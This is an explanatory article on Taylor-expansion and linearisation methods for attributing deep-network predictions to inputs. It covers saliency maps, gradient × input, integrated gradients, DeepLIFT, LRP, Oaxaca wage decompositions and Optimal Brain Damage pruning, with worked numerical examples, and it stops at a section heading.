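# Taylor-expansion and linearisation methods for explaining the predictions of deep networks

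## How a Taylor expansion assigns a prediction to its inputs

A deep neural network computes a prediction, usually a score for a class such as "car", from inputs such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Researchers can use Taylor's theorem to explain which inputs produced the prediction. The theorem approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by a polynomial whose coefficients come from the function's derivatives at that point. The simplest useful version has a constant and one linear term per input. Researchers read each linear term as that input's share of the prediction and call it the input's attribution score.

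### The network and its gradient

We write the network as a function f that maps a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) to one number. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the result, z. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z), so it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

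A classifier ends by computing a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(f_c), for class c, by the sum of exp(f_k) over all classes k. Explanations usually take the logit as f, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) do in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. This avoids two problems with probabilities. The probability of "car" can rise merely because the logit for "truck" fell, and probabilities barely change with the logits when the network is confident. With two classes and logits of 10 and 0, the leading class has a probability of 0.99995, and a small increase in its logit raises that probability by only about 0.00005 times as much.

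The gradient of f at a point is the vector of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each of which is the slope of the score when only xᵢ changes. Programs compute the gradient by backpropagation. They run the network forwards, store the intermediate values, then apply the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the inputs. At a ReLU, the program keeps the backward signal unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise, as Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*.

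For example, the network f(a, b) = 3·ReLU(2a − b) has two inputs and one hidden neuron. At (3, 5), the neuron's weighted sum 2a − b is 1 and the score is 3. Backpropagation starts with the score's derivative with respect to the neuron's output, which is 3. The ReLU's derivative is 1 at this point, so multiplying by the weights 2 and −1 gives the gradient (6, −3). At (2, 5), the weighted sum is −1 and the ReLU's derivative is 0, so both input derivatives are zero.

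One backward pass computes all the derivatives. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) contrasts this with forward-mode differentiation, which needs a separate pass for each input (784 passes for a 28 × 28 pixel image). Much of the appeal of Taylor methods comes from how little computation the gradient takes. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at often four or five times the computation needed to evaluate f once. However, the memory needed for the backward pass can grow in proportion to the number of operations in the network.

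### The expansion and its remainder

Choose a point r at which to take the derivatives. This is the expansion point. The first-order Taylor expansion estimates f at another point x as

f(x) ≈ f(r) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r) · (xᵢ − rᵢ).

The remainder is what the estimate leaves out. For a function with a continuous gradient it equals

R = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + t(x − r)) − ∂f/∂xᵢ(r) ] dt.

In this formula, the remainder depends on how far the gradient departs from its value at r along the straight line from r to x. If the gradient is constant along that line, the remainder is zero and the linear estimate is exact.

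A second-order expansion captures the beginning of that drift by adding

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ(r) · (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, separate the diagonal of this matrix from the rest. A diagonal entry measures how the slope in one input changes as the same input moves, so its term clearly belongs to that input. An off-diagonal entry measures how the slope in one input changes as a different input moves. Its term belongs to the pair, and nothing in Taylor's theorem fixes how to divide it between the two.

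Even with one input, the remainder can be much larger than the linear term. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope at 1 is about 0.034, so a linear estimate using that slope gives only about 3 per cent of the rise. The slope at 0 is 5, which gives an estimate about five times the actual rise.

### From linear terms to attribution scores

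Explaining f(x) with the expansion requires comparing x with a reference point r, often called a baseline, which represents the absence of whatever x contains. Common choices are an input of all zeros, the average of the training data, or, for images, a blurred copy of the input. The attribution score of input i is its derivative times its difference from the reference, ∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − rᵢ). The formulas above use r as both the expansion point and the reference point, but one can also take the derivatives at x and still measure the differences from r.

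The choice matters even for a function as simple as f(a, b) = ab. Suppose the input is (3, 5) and the reference is (2, 2). The output rises by 11, from 4 at the reference to 15 at the input. The derivative with respect to a is b, and the derivative with respect to b is a.

| Derivatives taken at | Gradient | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Actual change minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reference (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 · 1 = 2 | 2 · 3 = 6 | 8 | 3 |
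| the input (3, 5) | (5, 3) | 5 · 1 = 5 | 3 · 3 = 9 | 14 | −3 |

Multiplying out (2 + 1)(2 + 3) gives 4 + 2 + 6 + 3, which shows where the 3 comes from. The last term, (3 − 2)(5 − 2) = 3, is the interaction between a and b, and it appears only because both inputs changed. The linear terms omit this interaction when the derivatives are taken at the reference, but include it twice, once for a and once for b, when they are taken at the input, and so overshoot by 3. The Hessian of ab has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the second-order term at the reference is exactly 3 and leaves no remainder.

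The signs may differ in the original papers. Deng and colleagues expand at the input and step towards the reference, so for this example the linear terms are −5 and −9, the interaction is +3, and the total change from input to reference is −11.

The scores also depend on the reference. If the reference is (3, 2) instead of (2, 2), the output rises from 6 to 15 while input a stays the same, so b receives the whole change of 9. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the same function and regard both sets of scores as valid because they belong to different comparisons. This dependence can be awkward for images. Deng and colleagues point out that, with a black reference, a white pixel differs from the reference by nearly 255 and a black pixel by almost nothing, so the scores favour white pixels even where the object of interest is black.

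Some methods choose as the reference a root point, where the explained quantity is zero. The term f(r) then drops out, and the scores and the remainder add up to the whole output. But a function can have many root points, and they can give different scores. For example, the product ab equals 15 at the input (3, 5). Expanding around the root point (0, 5) assigns all 15 units to a, while expanding around (3, 0) assigns them all to b. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero and the remainder contains the entire output.

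Attribution scores have the property of conservation, or completeness, if they add up to the output or to its difference from the output at the reference. Neither row of the table conserves, because the scores total 8 and 14 rather than 11. The scores from the root points (0, 5) and (3, 0) do conserve, but they contradict each other about which input mattered. Conservation therefore shows that the scores add up correctly, but it is little evidence that they divide the output sensibly among the inputs. It is an even weaker test of a method's quality, because a method designed to conserve passes automatically.

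It helps to distinguish three questions: how the output responds to a small change in an input, how much of a particular output is due to each input, and how the output changes on average when someone sets an input to a given value.

The gradient alone measures how the output responds to small changes in the inputs. At (3, 5) it is (5, 3), so a nudge to a moves the product more than an equal nudge to b. Yet b has the larger attribution score, 9 against 5, because it lies further from the reference. Samek and colleagues make the same distinction for images, noting that partial derivatives show what change would make a picture look more or less like a car to the classifier, which differs from showing what in the picture is evidence for a car. A single expansion at (3, 5) also can't give the average effect of setting an input, because that effect depends on the values the other inputs take across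 the data. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that papers rarely state these assumptions.

### Linear regions of a ReLU network

As long as no neuron's sum changes sign, each ReLU in a network either passes its sum through or returns zero, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the gradient stays the same. If the straight line from the expansion point to the input stays inside one region, a first-order expansion has no remainder. For example, the network 3·ReLU(2a − b) has gradient (6, −3) at both the expansion point (2, 2) and the input (3, 5). The linear terms are 6 and −9, and their sum of −3 equals the change in the score from 6 to 3.

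The guarantee no longer holds across a boundary between regions. Between (2, 5) and (3, 5), the score rises from 0 to 3. The derivatives at (2, 5) are zero and predict no change, while those at (3, 5) predict a rise of 6. If the output weight were 3,000 instead of 3, the expansion at (2, 5) would be wrong by 3,000, although the gradient there would still be zero. More generally, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) state in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the error is unbounded when the expansion point and the input lie in different regions, because the two gradients may differ by any amount.

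Adding second-order terms does not help, because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero inside every region and undefined on the boundaries. All of the network's curvature, including interactions between inputs, is therefore at the boundaries. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing networks that use softplus, a close, smooth approximation of the ReLU.

The distance over which an expansion holds therefore depends on the size of the regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured this in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, using small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between roughly 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with 192 neurons, that is 0.002 to 0.008 on the scale of the pixel values. They also counted the regions along straight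 lines through the all-zero input and a training image, and found about as many regions as the network had neurons. This is far below the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. Even so, a digit and an all-zero image will very probably lie in different regions, which makes a single expansion a poor way to compare them. If the same rule holds for larger networks, their boundaries are even closer to the inputs.

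### The deletion test

Nobody has a list of true attribution scores for a deep network against which to check a method. The usual substitute is the deletion test: remove the inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and measure how fast the output falls. Samek and colleagues did this by overwriting patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, up to 100 patches or 15.7 per cent of the image. Their measure is the average drop in the score over the steps,

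1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], for k = 0, …, L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals; they then averaged over 5,040 images from each data set. A larger value means a better ordering. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, instead plot the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed and report the area under the curve, so there a small area is good. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses an area of the same kind under the name pixel-flipping.

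On f = ab the test has two steps, each of which removes an input by resetting it to its reference value of 2. Removing b first gives outputs of 15, 6 and 4, an average drop of 6.7. Removing a first gives 15, 10 and 4, an average drop of 5.3. Scores that rank b above a therefore do better on the test. Both rows of the table rank the inputs this way, and they get the same mark because only the order of the scores matters, even though one set sums to 8 and the other to 14.

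If removal instead means setting an input to zero, either order gives 15, 0 and 0, so the test can't be used to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. The replacement value also matters in practice. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used constant values instead of blurring, because a good classifier fills in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They also noted that any replacement can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for the image model VMamba, therefore runs the test twice, once with the mean colour and once with a Gaussian blur.

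For text, the inputs removed are tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5 per cent of the tokens at a time over 20 steps and measures how often the predicted class changes, rather than how far its probability falls. For any kind of input, the test measures only the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) objects that a network may use a different internal computation to reach its answer on the altered input, which a deletion curve would not reveal.

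## Earlier uses: wage gaps, ecological models and network pruning

The idea of using a linear approximation to divide a result among its inputs is older than deep learning. Economists broke down the wage gaps between groups of workers, ecologists ranked the variables in small neural networks, and engineers looked for weights they could delete from a network without harming it.

### Splitting a wage gap

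Average wages can differ between two groups because the groups differ in characteristics such as schooling and experience, because employers pay them differently for the same characteristics, or both. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, separated these two sources by fitting a linear wage equation to each group. A coefficient in the equation is the extra pay that goes with one more unit of a characteristic, such as a year of schooling.

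For groups A and B with mean wages ȳ, mean characteristics x̄ⱼ and coefficients βⱼ, the decomposition is

ȳ_A − ȳ_B = Σⱼ (x̄_Aj − x̄_Bj) · β_Aj + Σⱼ x̄_Bj · (β_Aj − β_Bj).

The first sum, the part due to characteristics, is the difference in average characteristics valued at group A's rates of pay. The second sum, the part due to coefficients, is how much more group B would earn at group A's rates if its average characteristics stayed the same. Each equation's constant counts as the coefficient of a characteristic that equals 1 for everyone.

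Suppose schooling is the only characteristic and both constants are zero. Group A averages 14 years of schooling and earns 2 units of pay per year of schooling, while group B averages 12 years and earns 1.5 units. The mean wages are 28 and 18, so the gap is 10. The difference in characteristics accounts for 2 × 2 = 4 of the gap, and the difference in coefficients accounts for 12 × 0.5 = 6.

One could equally value the extra schooling at group B's rate. Characteristics then account for 2 × 1.5 = 3 and coefficients for 14 × 0.5 = 7. The 1 that moves between the two parts is the interaction, 2 × 0.5, which exists because schooling and its rate of pay both differ, like the interaction in the product ab. Each version gives the whole interaction to one part, so the parts still add up to the gap. In his lecture notes *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions* (2009), Oaxaca calls the choice of rate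 the index number problem and lists compromises, such as valuing characteristics at the average of the two groups' rates. That gives 3.5 and 6.5 here, with half the interaction in each part.

The choice of rates depends on what everyone would earn in a market without discrimination, which the data don't show. Oaxaca (1977), in *The Persistence of Male-Female Earnings Differentials*, assumed that men's rates would apply to everyone, because the US equal-pay and civil-rights laws of 1963 and 1964 aimed to raise the earnings of women and minorities, not to lower anyone else's. He also took characteristics as given, although he acknowledged that women's schooling and job histories may reflect unequal opportunities. The part of the gap due to characteristics is therefore not necessarily fair. The part due to coefficients is also an imperfect measure of discrimination, because it includes the effect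 of any relevant characteristic missing from the equations.

Dividing the coefficient part among individual variables requires another arbitrary choice. Oaxaca's notes include an example from full-time professors in the United States. The gap between men's and women's salaries was 26.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), of which characteristics explained 17.6 and coefficients 9.0. One variable was the highest degree held, which a regression handles by omitting one category and measuring the others against it. With "no advanced degree" omitted, degree type contributed −19.3 log points to the coefficient part. With "PhD" omitted, it contributed −1.1, and the constant's contribution fell from 21.9 to 3.7. The choice of omitted category therefore changed the variable's score by about 18 log points without affecting the total or the quality of the fit.

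### The Taylor version for nonlinear models

Oaxaca's formula contains a Taylor expansion, which is easy to miss because the model is linear. Expanding group A's wage equation, G_A, around group B's mean characteristics, x̄_B, gives G_A(x̄_A) as G_A(x̄_B) plus the sum of the terms β_Aj · (x̄_Aj − x̄_Bj). This sum is the part of the wage gap due to characteristics. The expansion has no remainder because G_A is linear. Subtracting group B's mean wage, G_B(x̄_B), from both sides gives the whole decomposition.

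Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, used this observation to extend the method to nonlinear models, such as those for the probability of having a job or the length of unemployment. In these models, the derivative of the outcome with respect to each characteristic replaces the fixed coefficient, and the part due to characteristics gains a remainder term.

For example, suppose group A has 14 years of schooling and group B has 12. Group A's wage is 0.1 times the square of schooling, and group B's equation gives a wage of 10. Group A's equation gives 19.6 at 14 years and 14.4 at 12, so the wage gap is 9.6, of which 4.4 comes from the different equations and 5.2 from the two extra years of schooling. The slope of group A's equation at 12 years is 2.4, so the first-order term is 2 × 2.4 = 4.8, which leaves 0.4 of the 5.2 as the remainder.

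Economists had used a similar expansion earlier. Yun (2000), in *Decomposition Analysis for a Binary Choice Model*, applied one to the probit model, which passes a weighted sum of characteristics through the cumulative normal distribution to get a probability. He replaced the average of the individual probabilities with the probability for a person of average characteristics, then linearised the difference between the two groups' probabilities. His formula includes a separate remainder for each approximation. In his sample of US data from 1995, 81.9 per cent of white women and 75.3 per cent of other women took part in the labour market, and the differences in coefficients accounted for almost all of this gap.

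The remainder is awkward because no characteristic owns it. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, removed it by averaging the derivative along the straight line between the two groups' means:

score of characteristic j = (x̄_Aj − x̄_Bj) · ∫₀¹ ∂G_A/∂xⱼ(x̄_B + t(x̄_A − x̄_B)) dt.

In the schooling example, the average slope between 12 and 14 years is 2.6, and 2 × 2.6 is exactly 5.2. With several characteristics, the formula gives each one its first-order term plus its own summand from the previous section's remainder integral. The scores then add up exactly, but how the interactions are divided now depends on the choice of a straight line.

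The scores also depend on which gap one decomposes. In a nonlinear model, the average prediction for a group generally differs from the prediction for its average member. Bazen and colleagues used the prediction for the average member, so that two groups with the same mean characteristics have no gap due to characteristics. They applied the method to about 16,000 young people who left education in France in 2004, modelling how long each took to find a permanent job. The predicted wait was 15.2 months longer for those with immigrant parents, and differences in characteristics accounted for only 2.0 of those months. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, as Yun's approach does, the gap grew to 18.0 months, with still only 2.2 due to characteristics.

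This work led directly to explanations of neural networks. In *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) credit Bazen and Joutard with the Taylor decomposition of a nonlinear function, which they describe as a theoretical foundation for measuring how much each input matters to a prediction. Their method applies a separate expansion to each neuron.

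The formula is simpler for a network. A wage decomposition compares two groups that each have their own equation, while an explanation of an image compares two inputs to the same network, the image and a reference point. With only one function, the part due to coefficients is zero and the whole difference in output is due to the inputs. The drawback is that a researcher has to invent the reference image, whereas the mean characteristics of group B describe real people.

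### Ranking variables in ecological models

Ecologists used small neural networks to predict quantities such as the abundance of a species from its habitat, and wanted to know which variables the predictions depended on. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) compared seven ways of finding out in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, using a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests.

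One of the seven, the partial derivatives method, computes the derivative of the output with respect to each input at every observation in the dataset. Plotting the derivatives against the values of a variable shows where the prediction rises or falls with it. To rank the variables, the method squares the derivatives and adds them up over the N observations:

Sᵢ = Σₙ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x⁽ⁿ⁾) ]², for n = 1, …, N.

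For f(a, b) = ab and the three observations (3, 5), (1, 4) and (4, 2), the derivatives with respect to a are 5, 4 and 2, and those with respect to b are 3, 1 and 4. The sums of squares are S_a = 25 + 16 + 4 = 45 and S_b = 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. Variable a therefore ranks first over the dataset, although at (4, 2) the output is twice as sensitive to b as to a. Squaring also removes the sign, so a variable that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half can rank as high as one that always raises them. The ranking also depends on units, so the variables need a common scale first. For example, measuring a stream's depth in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its derivatives by 100 and its sum of squares by 10,000.

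The other methods examined the network's weights, perturbed the inputs, varied one input while holding the rest fixed, or added and removed variables step by step. Gevrey and colleagues judged the partial derivatives method the most useful because it gave the most complete results, and found the classical stepwise method the poorest. But they used field data on trout, which have no known true ranking to check the methods against. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, therefore repeated the comparison on simulated data in which they had set the importance of each variable themselves. The most accurate ranking came from a method that uses no derivatives. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. So a method that gives more complete results isn't necessarily more accurate.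 But summing weight products ignores the nonlinear functions between the layers, so it gives an input the same score whether or not the neurons it feeds are responding.

Montavon and colleagues point out that squared derivatives also have a Taylor interpretation. The expansion point is a tiny step from x against the gradient ∇f(x), at x − δ∇f(x), where δ is a small positive number. Each input differs from its value at the expansion point by δ times its derivative, so its first-order term is δ times its derivative squared. For example, the product ab has gradient (5, 3) at (3, 5). With δ = 0.001, the terms are 0.025 for a and 0.009 for b, and the output at the expansion point is 14.966. Almost all of the output of 15 stays in the constant term and is not attributed to either input.

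### Deleting weights from a network

Engineers have applied Taylor expansions to a network's weights as well as its inputs. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) wanted to make a network smaller without making it perform worse. They defined a weight's importance, or saliency, as the rise in training loss (the error that training minimises, averaged over the training examples) when that weight is deleted. Deleting each weight in turn and recomputing the loss would have taken too long, so they estimated the rise from derivatives.

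If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the loss E changes by

δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ,

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to weight i, and hᵢⱼ is an entry of the Hessian, now taken with respect to the weights. Three simplifications make this usable:

- Training has reached a local minimum. Every gᵢ is then zero, since otherwise a small step against the gradient would lower the loss further. The first-order term vanishes, which is why the method needs second derivatives at all.
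- The Hessian is diagonal. This drops the interactions between weights, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs. The full Hessian of a network with 2,600 weights has over 6 million entries, whereas computing the diagonal takes about as much work as computing the gradient.
- The loss is nearly quadratic, so terms beyond the second order are negligible.

Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, a change of −uᵢ, so its saliency is hᵢᵢuᵢ²/2. A weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 400 has a saliency of 2, while a weight of 1 with a second derivative of 1 has a saliency of 0.5. Pruning by size alone would remove the more important of the two.

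Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognised handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable weights and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting the least salient weights first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest first. The predicted rise agreed well with the actual one up to about 800 deletions, or 30 per cent of the weights, and was too low after that. When they retrained the network after the deletions, they could remove about 1,500 weights, or 60 per cent, with almost no change in performance on the training or test data. The 30 per cent figure is the better measure of how far the expansion was accurate, because the 60 per cent figure also depends on the remaining weights adapting during retraining.

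The assumption that the Hessian is diagonal is the weakest of the three. Suppose two weights both equal 1, the Hessian's diagonal entries are 4 and its off-diagonal entry is 3. Each weight has a saliency of 2, so the method predicts that deleting both raises the loss by 4. The interaction between them adds 3, so the loss actually rises by 7. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, argued that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights because it ignores these interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. In the example, raising the second weight to 1.75 reduces the increase in loss from deleting the first from 2 to 0.875.

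Later pruning criteria went back to using the first-order term, which takes less computation. At a minimum of the training loss, this term averages to zero over the training set but can be nonzero for individual examples. If a weight of 1 has loss derivatives of 2 and −2 on two examples, its first-order term averages to 0, but the term's absolute value averages to 2. These criteria therefore multiply a weight, or the output of a group of neurons, by its loss derivative on each example, and take the absolute value or the square before averaging.

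Oaxaca's method describes a gap between populations, the ecologists use sums of squares to rank variables across a dataset, and the pruning methods identify what to remove from a model. None of them explains why a network gave a particular input its score. Explaining that score requires derivatives at that input, and the errors of a linear estimate can't cancel as they might in an average over many people or examples.

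## Saliency maps and gradient × input

### The gradient as an explanation

The simplest way to explain one prediction is to compute the gradient at that input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, did this for classifiers that output a probability p for one of two classes. Their explanation vector for an input x is

η(x) = ∇p(x).

Some classifiers output only a label. For these, they fitted a second classifier that imitated the labels and took the gradient of its probabilities.

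Baehrens and colleagues' main test came from drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model with smooth probabilities, on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. Its inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five known to reduce toxicity had a mean rank of 138.

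The individual vectors also showed a pattern that was lost in the averages. Among ordinary compounds containing an epoxide, the gradient for epoxide was almost always positive. Among steroids it was just below zero, which fits an established finding that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic. This is better evidence than most explanation methods have, because the chemistry was known independently. But the comparison tests the classifier and the explanations together, so if the classifier had learned something false, correct explanation vectors would have contradicted the chemistry.

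Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. If the score for class c were a linear function of the image, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score isn't linear, so they replaced it near the image I₀ with its first-order Taylor expansion,

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

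Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman drew saliency maps by taking the absolute value of each derivative and keeping the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue therefore has a saliency of 0.5. They averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. Because the values are absolute, the map doesn't show whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it.

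Simonyan and colleagues then used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, although their network had learned only from class labels. They sampled the object's colours from the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest saliency, and the background's from the 30 per cent with the lowest. A standard segmentation program used these colours to divide the image, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They did this for each of the network's five most likely classes. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner and 50.0 per cent for the group's own 2012 entry, both of which had trained on the locations of objects.

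These figures depend on more than the saliency map. For 17.7 per cent of the validation images, the correct class was not among the network's top five, which no map could fix. On the other hand, the colour segmentation filled in parts of the object that the map had missed. The result shows that large derivatives fell on the object often enough to start a segmentation, but not that each pixel had the right score.

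### From sensitivity to contribution

At the image I₀ the expansion is exact, so S_c(I₀) = w · I₀ + b. A saliency map uses w and ignores the pixel values. Multiplying each derivative by its pixel value gives the separate terms of w · I₀. This method is gradient × input:

score of input i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

It is the first-order attribution score with the derivatives taken at the input and an all-zero reference point.

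*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model of two investments. The capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar is much better spent on the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000. The first investment contributes more even though the capital is more sensitive to the second, the same reversal as for the product ab.

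Multiplying the gradient by the input also removes the dependence on units that affected the ecologists' rankings, because a change of units that makes the gradient 100 times larger makes the input 100 times smaller.

Researchers originally proposed gradient × input because it made the maps sharper, which is a weak reason to trust it. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, describes the input as a filter that doesn't depend on the model. Black pixels score about zero, as they do with any black reference, so the map of a white digit on a black background can resemble the digit simply because the input contains it.

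### When the scores add up to the output

The gradient × input scores sum to w · I₀, so they miss the output by b. Euler's identity gives a condition under which b is zero. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number t multiplies its output by tᵏ:

f(tx) = tᵏ · f(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(tx) = k · tᵏ⁻¹ · f(x),

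and setting t = 1 gives Euler's identity,

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) = k · f(x).

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores, so these scores conserve a nonzero output only if k = 1. The product ab has degree 2, because doubling both a and b multiplies it by four. At (3, 5) its gradient is (5, 3), so the scores are 3 · 5 = 15 and 5 · 3 = 15. They sum to 30, twice the output of 15.

A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree 1. Doubling the inputs doubles every weighted sum in the first layer, each ReLU then returns twice as much or still returns zero, and the same happens in every later layer. The network 3·ReLU(2a − b) has gradient (6, −3) at (3, 5), so the scores are 18 and −15, and they sum to the output of 3. Adding a bias of 1 gives 3·ReLU(2a − b + 1), which raises the output to 6. The scores don't change, so they still sum to 3, and the other half of the output comes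 from the bias.

A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(tx) = t · f(x) for t > 0, and differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that ∂f/∂xᵢ is the same at tx as at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the straight line from zero to the input, so the many region boundaries that Hanin and Rolnick counted along such lines came from the networks' biases. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line and multiplies it by the input when the reference point is zero, so in a bias-free network it gives the same scores as gradient × input.

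### How four methods are related

Ancona and colleagues compared gradient × input with three other methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference point to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards layer by layer, dividing it among neurons in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT works similarly but uses the difference between each neuron's value and its value at the reference point.

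The ε-rule, one version of LRP, and the standard version of DeepLIFT are both forms of backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each path through the network, then adds up the paths. These two methods replace the slopes with ratios. In the table, φ is a neuron's nonlinear function, z is its input and z̄ is its input at the reference point r.

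| Method | Quantity in place of the slope | Final multiplication by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z), the slope itself | x |
| LRP, ε-rule | φ(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT | (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − r |

For a ReLU, φ(z)/z and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. LRP with the ε-rule is therefore the same as gradient × input in a ReLU network, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the network also has no biases, DeepLIFT with a zero reference is equivalent too, because every z̄ is then zero.

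The network ReLU(x − 1) shows how a bias can make the methods give different scores. At x = 3 the output is 2 and the slope is 1, so gradient × input and LRP both give x a score of 3. With a reference of x = 0, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2. DeepLIFT multiplies the change in x by the ratio of these two changes, which gives a score of 3 · 2/3 = 2. Integrated gradients also gives 2, because the gradient is 1 along two thirds of the line from 0 to 3 and 0 along the rest.

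Ancona and colleagues defined sensitivity-n to compare the methods experimentally. A method has this property if the scores of any n inputs sum to the fall in output when those inputs are set to zero. When n is the total number of inputs, this is conservation with a zero reference. They proved that none of the methods can have the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one score per input cannot represent interactions between inputs. When the model does behave linearly, all the methods agree.

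They then measured how close each method came. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n inputs and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output, then averaged it over 1,000 examples per dataset. The networks classified digits, photographs and film reviews. They also tested occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero and uses the fall in output as that input's score.

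Occlusion was the best at identifying the few most important inputs, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely except on an LSTM text model, which multiplies its internal signals together. LRP failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus functions, whose output isn't zero at z = 0. For softplus at z = 0.01, φ(z)/z is about 70, while the slope is about 0.5. All the methods matched on a shallow network for film reviews because it was nearly linear. On Inception V3, a much deeper network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of the scores wrong.

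The test treats an input of zero as absent, which favours methods that use zero as their reference. It also uses correlation, so scores that are all double their correct values do as well as correct ones.

### Inputs that matter but have no gradient

A gradient can be zero even though the input determines the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a row, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at a maximum, so the explanation vector is zero. They proposed using the second-order term of the expansion there. The eigenvector of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which the probability of leaving the class rises fastest. In this example it lies along the row, which identifies the relevant variable but doesn't show whether to move left or right,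 because both directions lead out of the cluster.

This remedy doesn't work where the function is flat, as they acknowledge, and ReLU networks can have completely flat regions. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero, so gradient × input gives x, the only input, a score of zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT avoid this failure because they compare the input with a reference. With a reference of zero, both give x a score of 1.

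### A tangent or a line fitted nearby

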